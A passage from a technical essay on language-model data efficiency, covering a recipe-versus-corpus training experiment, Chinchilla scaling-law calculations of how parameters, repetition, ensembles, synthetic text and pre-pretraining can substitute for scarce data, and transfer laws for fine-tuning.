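- 6 times from cheaper hardware,
- 5 times from better learning algorithms,
- 2.5 times from hardware-specific engineering, and
- 8 times from better data.

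Byrnes chose the last three factors to make the product come out right, so the example shows little more than that his account is possible. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Millidge proposed settling the question by training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with the same computation. Patel and Han's experiment from September 2026 does this on a larger grid, with one public recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages that a trained classifier selected from crawls of the whole web as the most likely to improve a model.

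Patel and Han trained models with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, they tried several model sizes to find the compute-optimal one for that recipe and corpus. Every run used the same tokenizer and maximum text length. They scored the models with OLMES, a set of ten benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. To compare two corpora, for example, they took the score a model reached when trained on the older one and looked for the smallest budget that reached the same score with the newer one.

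| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Saving in computation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better corpus | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Better recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

The 15 in the last row is the yearly rate compounded over six years. On this measure, the factor contributed by data was more than three times as large as the factor contributed by recipes. The result for recipes is close to Byrnes's earlier guess of 5-fold over seven years, or 26 percent a year.

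But the last row seems to conflict with Patel and Han's claim that the two gains are mostly independent. Independent gains should multiply to a factor of 44, whereas the interval for the joint rate, 1.49 to 1.65 a year, allows a factor of 20 at most. Patel and Han base their claim on a grid of all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at one budget, where adding a recipe effect to a corpus effect explains 88 percent of the variance in scores.

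These two findings can both be true, because the 88 percent is weaker evidence than it sounds. If most of the variance comes from the difference between good and bad corpora, an additive model will fit well even when the newest recipe and the newest corpus overlap in what they contribute. The grid also had only one training run per combination. Even if the gains in score add up, the savings in computation need not multiply, because reaching the old score with 15 times less computation means training a much smaller model, and modern recipes may help less at that size. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they combined their components.

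The size of each contribution therefore depends on which change comes first. If the factors of 12.0 for the corpus and 3.7 for the recipe are both measured from the 2019 baseline, the 2025 recipe added only a further factor of about 1.25 for a developer who already had the 2025 corpus. If the recipe came first, the corpus would have added a factor of 4. The corpus contributes more in either order, but multiplying the separate figures would overstate total progress.

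Patel and Han list several reasons why the balance could differ in frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Their largest compute budget is millions of times smaller than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Small models have little capacity, so junk in the training data harms them more. Large models might do better with a bigger, less filtered corpus, since heavy filtering would force them to repeat the same text dozens of times. Many recipe changes were also meant to keep large training runs stable or to reduce the compute needed to process long texts, and a test with small models and short texts doesn't measure these benefits.

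Results at larger scale suggest that filtering plays a smaller role. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web corpora at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, in which most of the older corpora were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. But the claimed gain for one newer corpus was a factor of ten, and the comparison predates UltraFineWeb, so it doesn't contradict the factor of 12.

The choice of benchmark also matters. The Pile, a corpus that includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and program code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to OLMES mostly testing knowledge that appears in ordinary English prose. A benchmark of patent law or biochemistry could easily have reversed the order. "Better data" in this experiment means data better suited to OLMES's ten tests, and a corpus that does best on them could be a poor choice for an expert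 field. Most of the later corpora are also selections from the same web crawl. Their results show how much developers gained from choosing pages well, which can only help up to a point, but not how much they could gain from synthetic data or records that experts are paid to write.

### The short lag of open models

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel makes a separate argument that data drives progress. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its combined index of capabilities. It earlier measured a gap of three months. Rivals can collect a closed model's answers through its paid interface and train on them, a technique called distillation, but this doesn't let them copy the model's architecture or training tricks. Patel reasons that if secret tricks were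 the main source of progress, rivals would find it harder to catch up.

The lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't download. One likely reason for the difference is that some developers of open models train on the public benchmark questions or very similar ones. The private figure could also be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on an unusual test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

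A short lag also has explanations other than data. One, given in Ho's review, is fast software progress. At 10-fold a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by more than half in four months, wherever the improvement comes from. Good algorithms could also spread quickly through papers, open releases and people changing jobs. Patel's argument depends on algorithms being hard to copy, but he gives no evidence on how long they stay secret.

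One comparison does support his view. By Epoch AI's estimates, the open model Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much training computation as GPT-5 and came out less than six months later, with almost the same index score (148 versus 150). Even at Ho's best-guess rate, the saving over that time would be only about 3-fold. Distillation could explain much of the rest. However, the estimate of GPT-5's computation is speculative, and the index scores are uncertain by much more than two points.

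Even if distillation explains the whole lag, the open models don't necessarily learn from less data in total. The student model may need few tokens because a larger model has already been trained on trillions. Ho makes the equivalent point about computation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training computation, but the 3 percent excludes the computation used to train the teacher.

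### From computation to tokens

Patel and Han's result for recipes can give a rough figure for data, with one assumption. Compute-optimal training increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so tokens grow as the square root of computation. If better recipes leave this proportion unchanged, then 3.7 times less computation means

$$\sqrt{3.7} \approx 1.9$$

times fewer tokens for the same score. This is arithmetic from their result, not something they measured. At that rate, sample efficiency would take more than six years to double.

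The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A recipe that only let developers use smaller models would save no tokens, while one that only improved learning from each token could save the full factor of 3.7. Even a 3.7-fold gain over six years is slow compared with Dorner's results for Atari, where sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months. It is also far below the more than 200-fold gain that the 2024 fit's nine-month doubling time would produce over the same period. That fit covers earlier years and includes the effects of better corpora and the switch to transformers, so it doesn't isolate improvements in the learner.

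The square-root rule suggests that the switch to transformers was a much bigger step. A 352-fold reduction in computation would correspond to about 19 times fewer tokens at 2023 scale, if the long extrapolation behind it holds. Most plausibly, sample efficiency made one large improvement around 2017 and has risen slowly since. This agrees with Patel's doubt that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, at least for pretraining with public recipes. Large developers may have better private recipes.

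### Larger training sets by choice

Developers have meanwhile come to use far more text. GPT-2 trained mostly on text like the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, while PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, used about 780 billion tokens. Patel puts today's frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, though he gives no source and developers rarely publish the number. Even the low end of his range is more than a thousand times the size of OpenWebText.

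The ratio of training tokens to parameters has also risen. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM on 1.44, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Patel and Han say that frontier models are now up to 100 times overtrained by Chinchilla's standard, which makes both reinforcement learning and serving customers cheaper.

None of this growth shows that models have become worse at learning from data, since today's models perform far better than GPT-2. Overtraining also raises the token count without any change in the learner. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for the scaling law above make it possible to calculate how much:

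| | Chinchilla | Smaller model with the same predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14.5 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 1,450 |
| Training computation | 5.9 × 10²³ | 8.7 × 10²³ |

The smaller model costs about one and a half times as much to train but only a seventh as much to run for each token, so it saves money for a company with many users. It needs ten times as much text, which makes its measured sample efficiency a tenth as high, even though both models use the same architecture and learning algorithm. The token counts of commercial models mostly reflect how cheap web text has been relative to the cost of serving users.

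## How far parameters and compute can stand in for text

A developer who runs short of text can train a larger model on it, repeat it more times, or change the training method so that the model learns more from each token. All three take extra computation. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent, so developers have more reason each year to use computation in place of text. The scaling law from the last section can be used to calculate how many extra parameters would make up for a given shortage of text, though only for one training recipe at a time.

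### The terms of the Chinchilla law

The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called the Chinchilla law, splits the loss into three parts:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because most sentences could continue in several ways.
- A/N^α is the loss that comes from having only N parameters. It would remain even with unlimited text.
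- B/D^β is the loss that comes from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of D tokens.

The exponents determine how quickly the two terms shrink. With β = 0.28, for example, doubling the text reduces the last term by 18 percent.

The published constants contain an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the colours of a published chart, fitted the formula again and got different values. The original team confirmed that the values differed because its own fitting program had averaged the runs' errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early.

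| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter exponent α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Optimal tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's budget | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit is a better guide than the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published. They trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, and their two other methods of finding the optimum also gave roughly that ratio, but the published constants imply a different one.

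### The most data that parameters can save

Suppose a developer has a compute-optimal model and wants to reach the same loss with less text. Computation is C = 6ND, so at a fixed budget 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent fewer tokens. The parameter term then falls by α percent of its value, and the data term rises by β percent of its value. At the optimum, the two changes cancel:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

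(Because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives.) The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the loss above the floor is

$$L - E = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Now let N grow without limit. The parameter term disappears, so a smaller dataset D∞ gives the same loss if its data term alone equals the old total:

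$$\frac{B}{D_\infty^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{D}{D_\infty} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The constants A, B and E cancel, so under the law the limit is the same for small and large models. It is 8.5 with the original exponents and 7.1 with the refitted ones. The refitted limit stays between 6.6 and 7.8 if either exponent changes by one standard error.

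Adding parameters without limit removes only the parameter term, which is about half of the loss above the floor. The data term can then roughly double without raising the loss, and because that term changes slowly with D, about a seventh of the text is enough. For Chinchilla, the refitted formula gives a parameter term of 0.082 and a data term of 0.075, so an infinitely large model would reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion.

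The same algebra gives the saving for a finite increase in size:

| Parameters, relative to compute-optimal | Data saved, original exponents | Data saved, refit | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times | 2.7 to 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times | 17 to 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times | 6.3 times | 137 to 160 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times | unlimited |

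The first tenfold increase in computation saves enough text to be fairly worthwhile, but after the first hundredfold, even a very large further increase saves little more.

### Patel's factor of ten

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this limit to dispute the common claim that models would learn as efficiently as people if they had as many parameters as the brain has connections. He says unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 10, while people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models.

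His figure is right for a compute-optimal model. But by Patel and Han's own figure, frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. This makes a big difference, because an overtrained model is small for its data and most of its loss above the floor comes from the parameter term. Suppose a developer divides the compute-optimal N by 10 and multiplies D by 10, which leaves computation unchanged and raises the ratio of tokens to parameters 100-fold. The limit becomes

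$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,10^{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

or 163 with the refitted exponents and 204 with the original ones. If the developer instead keeps the model size and trains on 100 times as many tokens, the limits are 179 and 140.

The developer could get most of this saving with a compute-optimal model, which would reach the same loss with four to five times as many parameters, about 1/23 of the text and a fifth of the training computation. The remaining factor of 7 to 8.5 requires a model larger than the compute-optimal size.

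Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model, a 20-fold difference. According to the formula, a 20-fold increase in parameters would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 60 if the original model was overtrained 100-fold.

So Patel's limit is around 20 times too low for heavily overtrained models, which weakens his argument but doesn't refute it. A factor of 200 would reduce a million-fold gap to 5,000-fold and a thousand-fold gap to 5-fold. He also says that different constants would not change the nature of the result. The limit is indeed finite for any positive exponents, but its size depends heavily on them. With equal exponents, the limit is 2^(1/β), which is about 7 for the refitted β and 1,024 for an exponent of 0.1.

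### Where the law stops fitting

All these limits rely on the Chinchilla law far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, mostly trained on several tokens per parameter, whereas unlimited parameters would bring that ratio to zero.

The few runs near that end fit badly. Besiroglu and colleagues found five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models trained with similar compute. They couldn't explain these losses and left the five runs out of their main fit. This makes sense for finding the best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, which is near 20 tokens per parameter, but it means the refitted exponents don't reflect the runs most similar to the case the limit describes.

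The formula also assumes that N and D act independently, so cutting the unique tokens from 400 million to 100 million should raise the loss by the same amount in small and large models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss rose more in larger models, in tests on models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that made several passes over the text. If the same holds for much larger models, extra parameters help less when text is scarce, and the true saving is smaller than the formula predicts.

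Other tests show problems with extrapolation too. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones grew. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla law with one in which model size and data interact. When both were fitted to a restricted set of runs, the Chinchilla law's error far outside the fitted range was about six times the other law's. With a full grid of runs, the two laws did almost equally well at that distance. Extrapolation can therefore still be useful, but the factors of 7 and 200 are rough guides.

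In practice, developers could not approach the limit just by enlarging the model. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with the usual settings, tuning the number of passes for each model size. The loss was still higher at 1.4 billion parameters than at 600 million, because the larger model overfitted.

The limit is also specific to one recipe, since the constants describe how a particular design learns under particular settings, and a better recipe has different constants. If two recipes have the same floor E and exponent β, but the better one has half the B, it needs 2^(1/β) times less text once parameters are plentiful. At the refitted β, that is 6.6 times less, almost as large a saving as unlimited parameters would give.

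### Going over the text again

The simplest change to the recipe is to repeat the text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained over 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. They found that repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to four passes. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model that made one pass over 178 billion.

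Further passes are worth less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data,

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right),$$

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repeat passes and R* a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over the text count as 3.7 times the text, and 16 passes count as 10.5 times. No number of passes can count as more than 16 times.

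Even this formula is too optimistic for large numbers of epochs. Some of their models trained for 44 epochs, and the loss began to rise partway through. The formula can't represent that rise because it assumes an extra pass never raises the loss.

Repeating data works best with a larger model. With 100 million unique tokens, the compute-optimal model for a single pass has only about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest loss by increasing both parameters and epochs 20- to 60-fold, which took about 7,000 times the computation and cut the loss by more than half. They note that 100 million tokens is roughly what a filtered web corpus contains in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. They also found that mixing Python code into English text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

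### Regularisation, ensembles and distillation

Kim and colleagues changed the standard recipe in two steps, with an estimated 5.17-fold saving. They tested their version mainly on 200 million tokens of web text, with models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The first change was much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls every weight towards zero during training. The best setting for the larger models was over 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew.

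They then trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. As with the Atari ensemble, this helps because the models make different mistakes. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the fitted limit for a single regularised model of any size. The ensemble worked best when each member made twice as many passes over the text, with half as much weight decay, as a model meant to be used alone. This made each member overfit more, but probably in different ways.

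| Recipe at 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Data saved at that limit | Data saved by the best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, tuned | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The 5.17 figure requires infinitely many infinitely large models. The last column is safer because it uses systems that Kim and colleagues actually trained, the best of which was an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models. They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings. The fitted curves for all three recipes had almost the same exponent and floor, which implies a constant saving at any amount of data. However, each curve was fitted to only four corpus sizes.

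An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model because every member has to process every prompt. Distillation removes most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues generated unprompted text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single new model on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The new model was one-eighth the size of the ensemble but kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over a single model. Even a model trained partly on the output of one model of the same size outperformed that model. Neither case added outside information, so the gain came from better use of the same 200 million tokens.

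Another experiment is closer to the situation of a specialised field because it starts from a pretrained model. Kim and colleagues continued pretraining the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the settings from an earlier paper averaged 39.2 percent. They report this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency.

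That number exaggerates the effect of the new methods. The comparison model used the earlier paper's batch size (the amount of text processed between updates), which was evidently a poor choice. At 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch alone raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5. Repeated passes added 1.3 points and ensembling another 4.8. A well-tuned model trained on all 73 billion tokens might have beaten the ensemble. Stronger weight decay did not help here, although it mattered a lot for small models trained from scratch.

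### Masking and better tuning

In 2026, Xu and colleagues made further improvements by hiding random words in the input and training the model to predict the next token from both the damaged and the intact text. This prevents the model from relying on memorised word sequences. On 100 million tokens, it lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, on top of the gains from strong weight decay. They estimate that masking is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text at budgets of 200 to 400 million tokens. It saves data but uses more computation, because each batch needs a second pass through the network.

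Their experiments also correct an earlier claim. Diffusion language models fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, and other researchers had found that they learn more from scarce data. With the usual weak weight decay, Xu and colleagues found the same: for models of 257 million parameters, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. Strong weight decay brought these down to 3.48 and 3.42. The reported advantage was thus mostly due to poor settings for ordinary models. (The loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper bound, so the small remaining difference doesn't show which is better.)

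Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found a similar problem in recent scaling laws for repeated data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(U(1+R))^{\beta}} + P R^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

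The last term grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as unique text increases. The runs behind this law all kept weight decay fixed. Baron and colleagues calculated that for 100 million tokens, the law's best achievable loss starts to rise once the budget passes about 10¹⁸ operations. Developers can leave some of their compute unused, so a larger budget should never raise the best achievable loss, and a prediction that it does shows that the training recipe is bad.

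Baron and colleagues fitted rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to the amount of text, the model size and the number of passes. Their models had 30 to 398 million parameters and were trained on 25 to 400 million unique tokens. They then added the number of ensemble members to the scaling law and tested the new recipe on 100 million tokens, with up to 12 times the compute of the runs they had fitted. The older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. The new one reached 3.27 with the same budget and just under 3.20 at 10²⁰, where it was still improving.

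With the tuning rules but no ensembles, the loss eventually rose again, perhaps because the rules were then being applied to larger models and more passes over the data than anyone had measured. Past a certain point, the best use of more compute was to train more ensemble members, keeping model size and the number of passes roughly constant.

By their rule of thumb, adding a second model to the ensemble becomes worthwhile at about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens, which is several thousand times what a compute-optimal single pass would need. Ensembles therefore make sense only for developers who cannot get more text.

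### The Slowrun contest

The NanoGPT Slowrun, the benchmark with 100 million tokens and unlimited computation, has drawn attention to these methods. Contestants compete for the lowest loss on unseen text. According to *q0* (2026), the contest converts that loss into a data-efficiency score using a reference curve, which gives the lowest loss among three sizes of nanochat model at each amount of training text. The score is the amount of text at which the curve reaches the contestant's loss, divided by 100 million. The baseline in *q0* matches the curve at 1 billion tokens, so it is 10 times as data-efficient by this measure, and the paper's own methods improve on it.

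This factor of 10 isn't comparable with the 5.17 that Kim and colleagues report, because the two use different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared their recipe with a standard one whose model size and number of passes they had tuned for scarce data. The nanochat curve is a much weaker baseline at the start, with a loss of 4.73 at 100 million tokens and 3.88 at 200 million. It is also nearly flat further along, falling by only 0.08 between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens, so a contestant who lowers the loss by that much raises the score from 10 to 14.

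### New text from the old corpus

A developer can also use computation to write new training text. If a stronger model writes it, this is distillation, and the new text draws on that model's own training data. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining avoids this by training the writer on the same corpus. Hashimoto, in *Back to the future*, a lecture on data-efficient language models, describes three steps:

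1. Search the corpus for pairs of documents on related subjects.
2. Train a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. Apply this model to the whole corpus, and train a new model on a mixture of real and generated documents.

Ordinary pretraining treats every document as separate, so a model is not directly trained to recognise that a news report and an encyclopedia entry describe the same thing. Writing a new document related to an existing one requires working out what the existing one is about, so the output is more varied than a paraphrase.

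In one experiment, Hashimoto's team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, made up of 10 billion tokens of real text repeated 12.5 times and 75 billion generated tokens. Hashimoto says that runs with a trillion-token budget captured about half of the gain that fresh data would have given. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that models of 3 and 6 billion parameters achieved up to 60 percent of the gain in question answering that came from having 20 times as much unique text.

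Because returns diminish, half of the gain from 20 times the text corresponds to less than 10 times the text. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, a rough conversion puts half the gain at √20, or about 4.5 times as much text, and 60 percent at about 6 times. The team also used an outside model to find the related documents, so the method isn't entirely self-contained.

For small specialised collections, Hashimoto describes a variant called EntiGraph. A language model lists the people, objects and ideas in a few hundred books, then writes about the connections between groups of them. A model that continues its pretraining on these texts gets better at answering questions without the books, and improves steadily as the amount of generated text grows. An existing model writes the texts in response to prompts, so some of what it adds may come from its own training data.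 EntiGraph can teach a trained model the contents of a small library, but this doesn't show that a model could learn a language from that library.

### Practice on brackets and cellular automata

Pre-pretraining goes further and starts with data that contains no language. Researchers hope that a model can learn general skills, such as tracking connections between distant parts of a sequence, from patterns that a program can generate in unlimited amounts. One source is k-Dyck, which consists of sequences of several types of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually be closed. Another is the neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same hidden rule, set by a small random network. The model has to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one.

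Among the first results, a model of 1.6 billion parameters that began with 164 million automaton tokens ended with 5.7 percent lower perplexity on text, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that the automaton tokens helped more than a similar first stage on ordinary web text, even one with ten times as many tokens. The gain from brackets was smaller, about 2 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.6 billion tokens of text.

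*Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, from October 2026, traces much of the automaton result to the size of the random starting values for the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. Its experiments reproduced a gain of 5.4 percent with the original settings. Much smaller starting values improved the model without pre-pretraining more than the one with it, and the gap closed.

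Pre-pretraining still helped models with 336 million parameters and well-chosen starting values when they had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, provided its computation was added to the normal budget. The benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens.

But with 100 million tokens and 10¹⁸ operations in total, using spare computation for more passes over the text led to a lower loss than any of the synthetic data. Pre-pretraining also did not beat training on text alone when text was plentiful, with budgets of up to 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or when a model of 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. The models gradually lost the skills they had learned from synthetic data once they started training on real text. Mixing in synthetic data throughout training prevented this loss of skills but did not significantly improve the loss on text.

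The evidence so far favours repeating scarce text over pre-pretraining on brackets, but some questions remain open. Some models with pre-pretraining did better on individual benchmarks at the smallest budget, and a concurrent study at larger scales reports benchmark gains but does not report a lower loss.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

The experiments in this section are much smaller than frontier training runs. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens, and Patel's lowest figure for a frontier model is about 6,000 times as much. The tests of masking, tuning rules and ensembles by Xu and Baron used at most 400 million. The bootstrapping experiments and Muennighoff's work on repetition used tens of billions, still a small fraction of a frontier corpus.

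Nobody has shown publicly that a fivefold saving persists at that size, or that savings from different methods multiply. A developer who enlarged an overtrained model, added an ensemble and generated new text might save much less than the product of the three separate savings, since all three methods help a model get more out of the same corpus.

Compute is a clearer obstacle. If each member of Kim's best ensemble made 16 passes over the 200 million tokens of text, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 11,000 times as many as a compute-optimal single pass. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about four days. At the same multiple, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, thousands of times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

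Data-poor fields can therefore use methods that frontier developers can't apply to their whole corpus. These methods would lower the loss on text similar to what those fields already have. The mathematics experiment is the only one here that tests such a gain on harder problems, and it began with 4 billion tokens, far more than has ever been written in many expert fields.

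## Learning a new task from few examples after pretraining

Developers in a small field usually start with a model that someone else has pretrained on trillions of tokens, then teach it the new task with a few dozen to a few thousand examples. This can work because the model already has most of the representations it needs, meaning internal patterns of numbers that stand for features of the input. For example, an airline that wants to sort complaints by urgency only has to show the model which features make a complaint urgent, because the model can already recognize a deadline or a missed connection.

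Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining has left a model with a million candidate rules for sorting the complaints, and that each labelled example eliminates half of those that remain. Twenty examples are enough to find the right rule, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A learner that starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates needs a thousand examples. If the right rule isn't among the million, the model has to form a new representation, which usually takes far more data. The number of examples a real network needs depends in a similar way on what it has already learned, although it doesn't store a list of rules.

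### What pretraining is worth in examples

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this saving in units of data. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from scratch and others had first been pretrained on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much *additional* Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

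$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta},$$

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N the number of parameters.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Take a model with 100 million parameters, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 100,000 characters of Python. The formula gives a D_T of about 165 million characters, so pretraining multiplies the Python by about 1,650. With 10 million characters of Python, D_T is 380 million and the multiplier is only 38. Pretraining is thus worth most to those with the least data. (The formula is approximate. For a 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters, it gives a multiplier of about 470, while the measured curve shows roughly 1,000.)

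Hernandez and colleagues also concluded that making a model 10 times larger is about equivalent to using 100 times more fine-tuning data. Both changes raise D_T by a factor of about 2.3. With the constants for mixed pretraining, the same calculation makes a tenfold larger model equivalent to 9,000 times more data. This figure is so large mostly because extra Python data adds very little to D_T when α is small.

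The benefit of pretraining on English text might have come from Python mixed into it. To test this, the team added Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text, about the amount that would have explained the results for their larger models. If hidden Python had been responsible, the effective data should have doubled. It instead rose 4.5-fold, so most of the benefit did come from English.

Pretraining can also hurt. When Python was plentiful, small pretrained models never caught up with models trained from scratch, an effect the team called ossification. They suggest that the pretrained weights had become too hard to change for the models to learn new information, though better tuning might have solved the problem. The formula covers only scarce Python data, and the team didn't test whether it holds for labelled examples or reinforcement learning.

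### Larger models and more pretraining

Later work gives a clearer idea of where pretraining stops helping. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted the fine-tuning loss of a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a formula of the form

$$L = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where p is the amount of pretraining, f the amount of fine-tuning data and E the loss floor. G is the transfer gap, the part that no amount of pretraining on the same corpus removes. Solving for f gives the fine-tuning data needed to reach a chosen loss:

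$$f = \left(\frac{A\,p^{-\alpha} + G}{L - E}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

As p grows, the first term in the numerator approaches zero and f stops falling. A few examples are enough if G is small, but when G is large, as one would expect for a subject the pretraining corpus barely covers, a developer has to collect more data however good the pretrained model is.

Larger models usually need fewer examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters to translate and summarise. They found that the loss above the floor is proportional to

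$$\frac{1}{X^{\alpha}\,D_f^{\beta}},$$

where D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples and X is either model size or the amount of pretraining data. Model size usually had the larger exponent, so enlarging the model helped more than pretraining it for longer. They also tested methods that leave the original weights alone and train a small number of added ones. For these, the exponent for model size was clearly larger than the exponent for examples, which implies that doubling the model more than halves the examples needed. The exponents varied a lot between tasks, however, and the formula's predictions for the largest model were sometimes poor.

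In reinforcement learning, the advantage of size levels off. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Larger models failed fewer test problems after the same number of training problems, and their failure rate also fell faster as the number grew. But the rate of improvement k followed

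$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N},$$

which can never exceed K_max, and beyond 32 billion parameters the gains were small. A second model family showed the same pattern.

Tan and colleagues also found that models can reuse training problems. With the total amount of training fixed, going over a smaller set of them up to 25 times did no significant harm, though 100 times led to overfitting. Web text, by contrast, loses much of its value after about four passes. One likely reason is that the model makes new attempts at a problem, so it learns from different text on every pass.

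### A grammar book in the prompt

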